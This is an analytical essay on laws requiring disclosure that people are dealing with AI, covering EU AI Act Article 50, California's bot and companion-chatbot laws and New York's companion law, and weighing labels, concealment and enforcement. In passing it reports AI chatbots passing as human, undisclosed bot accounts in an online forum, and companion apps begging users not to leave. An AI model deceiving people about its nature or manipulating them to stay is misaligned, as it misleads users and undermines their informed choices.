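The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. It distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, from deployers, which use one professionally. California and New York have narrower laws. California's older law defines a "bot" as an automated online account, whether or not it can converse.

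| Rule | Who must tell whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, conversations | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | By the start of the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, content | Deployers must tell the audience about deepfakes and some texts on public matters | By the first time someone sees or hears it | The same |
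| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot to mislead people in order to sell something or sway a vote must disclose the bot to escape liability | No time stated | None stated in the section |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators must tell users who might otherwise be misled, and all users they know to be minors | For minors, a reminder at least every three hours | Possible civil claims |
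| New York's companion law | Companion operators must tell every user | At the start, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |

The European duties are in Article 50 of the AI Act and have applied since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, the exception for obvious cases applies if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would realise they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says providers should read this exception narrowly. It also limits the duty to AI that communicates directly with the person in a real two-way exchange. The duty would seem not to cover a helpline volunteer who passes on sentences written by AI, since a human stands between the AI and the person seeking help.

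Providers must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. The Act exempts help with standard editing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market four more months to comply, until 2 December 2026. Deployers must label deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that look authentic, in a way that people can see or hear, so machine-readable marks are not enough. For obvious art and satire, they only have to disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work.

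Text needs a label only if a deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The deployer can still leave the label off if someone has reviewed the substance of the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Running a spell-checker does not count as review. People who use AI privately, for example to write to a date or post a deepfake for fun, have no duties under the Act. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

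A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to meet the rules on marks and labels. It was finalised in June 2026, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The Commission says signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. But according to the preamble to the Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so a signatory could still be found in breach. The code does not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Chatbot providers decide for themselves how to do that, with help from the Commission's guidelines.

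California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is narrow. It bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity only when the purpose is both to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication and to sell something or influence a vote. A bot that posed as a person while describing a product accurately might be lawful. The undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview sold nothing and asked for no votes, so the law would probably not have covered them either. The California Legislature's *CA AB410* (2025) would have closed much of this gap. BillTrack50 summarises the bill as requiring bots to disclose what they are at first contact and to answer truthfully when people ask. A committee held the bill in August 2025.

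California's newer law requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, according to a California State Senate summary. For known minors, the law (California Legislature, *CA SB243*) requires disclosure in every case, plus regular reminders that must also suggest a break. The law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises companies to consider notifying even users who probably know they are talking to a chatbot. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that California's governor signed further bills in September 2026 to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

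*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* has no exception for users who already know they are talking to a machine. It took effect in November 2025 and protects people of every age. Only New York's attorney general can enforce it, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

### How the labels fit the behaviour

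The European rule on conversations requires disclosure by the start of the first interaction, when the evidence suggests it matters most. This rules out the late disclosure that preserved the chatbot's sales in the telephone experiment. A patient who would rather admit a drinking problem to a machine also needs to know early enough to speak freely.

The obviousness test is a weak point. GPT-4.5 passed as human in the Turing test experiment even though the interrogators were looking for a machine, and providers have an incentive to decide that their customers would not be fooled. The test also concerns an average person, while a confused or very lonely user may need the notice most. New York avoids this argument by requiring the notice regardless, which means telling many people what they already know. That seems a good tradeoff when the notice is one sentence long.

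Disclosure can also reduce the comfort people get from a supportive message or the gains they make by cooperating. But designers can limit these losses honestly, for example by letting people talk to the machine before they decide whether to cooperate with it.

Labeling political messages as AI-written did little to weaken them, so a law requiring labels on every AI-written argument would probably leave most of those arguments as effective as before. Readers would still learn something they may want to know. But a government that relied on labels to counter propaganda might put off measures that work better.

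A label also doesn't reveal motive. Users of a companion app can't learn from it that the company earns more when they stay, and a reminder every three hours comes too late for someone who tries to leave after ten minutes and gets a message begging them not to. Article 50 has a similar gap. Deployers of emotion recognition systems must tell people that the system is operating but, as the European Commission explains, need not say what it is for.

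The largest gap concerns people who use AI to write or do other work for them. Article 50 would not require most of the disclosures that Schilke and Reimann studied, such as a graphic designer telling a client that they used AI or an applicant admitting that AI wrote the cover letter. People who disclose this lose trust, and those who don't are unlikely to be found out, so probably few will volunteer it.

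Extending the law to messages that people write with AI help would be difficult. Jakesch and colleagues note that a notice hardly seems necessary on every message written with autocorrect or a translation tool. If every email carried an AI notice because its author had fixed a comma with AI, readers would learn nothing from the notice, and people already ignore most notices. The European exemption for reviewed text is a reasonable compromise for journalism, where an editor is responsible for what is published. It is less satisfactory for a letter of condolence, because the recipient cares whether the sender meant it, and a careful review of the AI's draft doesn't show that.

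### A right to know, or permission to conceal

The Commission justifies the notice by saying that it lets people make informed decisions about the interaction and adjust their trust. The argument against disclosure is that people are worse off if knowing they are dealing with a machine makes them cooperate less with a bot that plays well or refuse a good loan. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggested that people might therefore agree in advance to let some machines conceal what they are.

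This is a serious argument when the label leads people into a plain mistake. Someone who defects against a bot because they wrongly expect it to defect loses money, and hiding the label would have helped. But much of the effect of labels does not look like a mistake. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants waited just to have a human read about their experience. If a machine had read it under a human name, they would have felt satisfied without getting what they had waited for. Anyone who hides the machine in such a case is deciding for the other person that their preference doesn't count.

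Concealment also harms people outside the conversation. Each time readers discover a hidden machine, they have more reason to suspect the next stranger, and since they can't tell who is human, much of that suspicion falls on people who wrote their own words. A customer who agrees to the concealment can't consent for everyone else it harms. In Dvorak's experiment, uncertainty about who was human did not make players treat their partners noticeably worse, but it may do more harm when people are deciding whether to believe someone's account of their own life.

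On balance, the case for disclosure is stronger than the case for concealment wherever someone is deciding whether to buy from, confide in or rely on a partner. Concealment is easiest to defend in research where participants have agreed to take part and are told the truth afterwards, or in a game where players have agreed that any player might be a machine. Telling people "your partner may be a person or an AI" would preserve some of the benefit of concealment without lying to them. But Article 50 leaves no obvious room for this in ordinary services, because people who are talking to an AI must be told that they are.

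### Beyond the label

The simplest addition would be to name whoever is behind the machine and what they gain. "This assistant belongs to the insurer and cannot approve claims" is more useful to a customer than the label "AI". People seem more open to a machine's arguments when they believe it has no motive, and this disclosure would weaken that belief. It might also make people more generous to machines that earn money for someone, as von Schenk and colleagues' results suggest. The European rule for published text already relies on somebody taking responsibility, and the rule for conversations could do the same.

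Jakesch and colleagues propose giving AI systems "AI accents" that make them recognisable from their language. A voice assistant might have an unmistakably synthetic voice, so that people who skip the notice would still know it is a machine. This suits companies willing to be honest, but a company that profits from passing its chatbot off as human would leave the accent out. People who expect AI to have an accent would then be even more likely to take the chatbot for human, just as they would trust unlabelled profiles more when most AI profiles have labels.

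Under another approach, called proof of personhood, humans show that they are human. A service checks that someone is a real individual, perhaps by meeting them or scanning their eye, and gives them a credential that websites can verify without learning their name. This works without anyone having to spot AI text, and it could make it much harder for one operator to run thousands of false accounts. But it proves only that a person holds the account, and that person can still paste in an AI's words or rent the credential to someone else. It would also exclude people who can't or won't be checked, so it suits a vote or a petition better than ordinary conversation.

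Some organisations could have a person take the reports they can't verify, since people in the Zurich experiment lied less to a person than to a form. An insurer might have staff take claims that rest only on the customer's word and leave the rest to software. A clinic might instead use software to ask about drink or drugs. Both should tell people whether they are dealing with a person or software, since the benefit depends on what people believe. When the conversation is used to decide something important about the customer, as in the insurance example, a person should be able to review the result even if software took the report.

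None of this changes the incentive to conceal a machine unless somebody checks. Regulators can't tell by reading a conversation whether a machine took part, but they can pose as customers, much as De Freitas and colleagues did on companion apps. They could ask each chatbot whether it is human, early in the conversation and again after an hour. California's failed bill would have made such tests simple because it required truthful answers, and a false answer in a saved transcript is hard to explain away. Inspectors with access to a company's records could also compare the conversations it handled by machine with the ones it disclosed.

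Regular tests would matter more than larger fines for small companies, because a company that may not survive the maximum fine can't be deterred by raising it. If inspectors find one hidden chatbot in two instead of one in ten, the damage from discovery has to be only twice the loss from disclosure, rather than ten times, to make disclosure the better choice. These checks work only for companies that run many conversations. Inspectors will never read most of the cover letters and condolence messages that people write with AI, so those writers will decide for themselves whether to disclose it.
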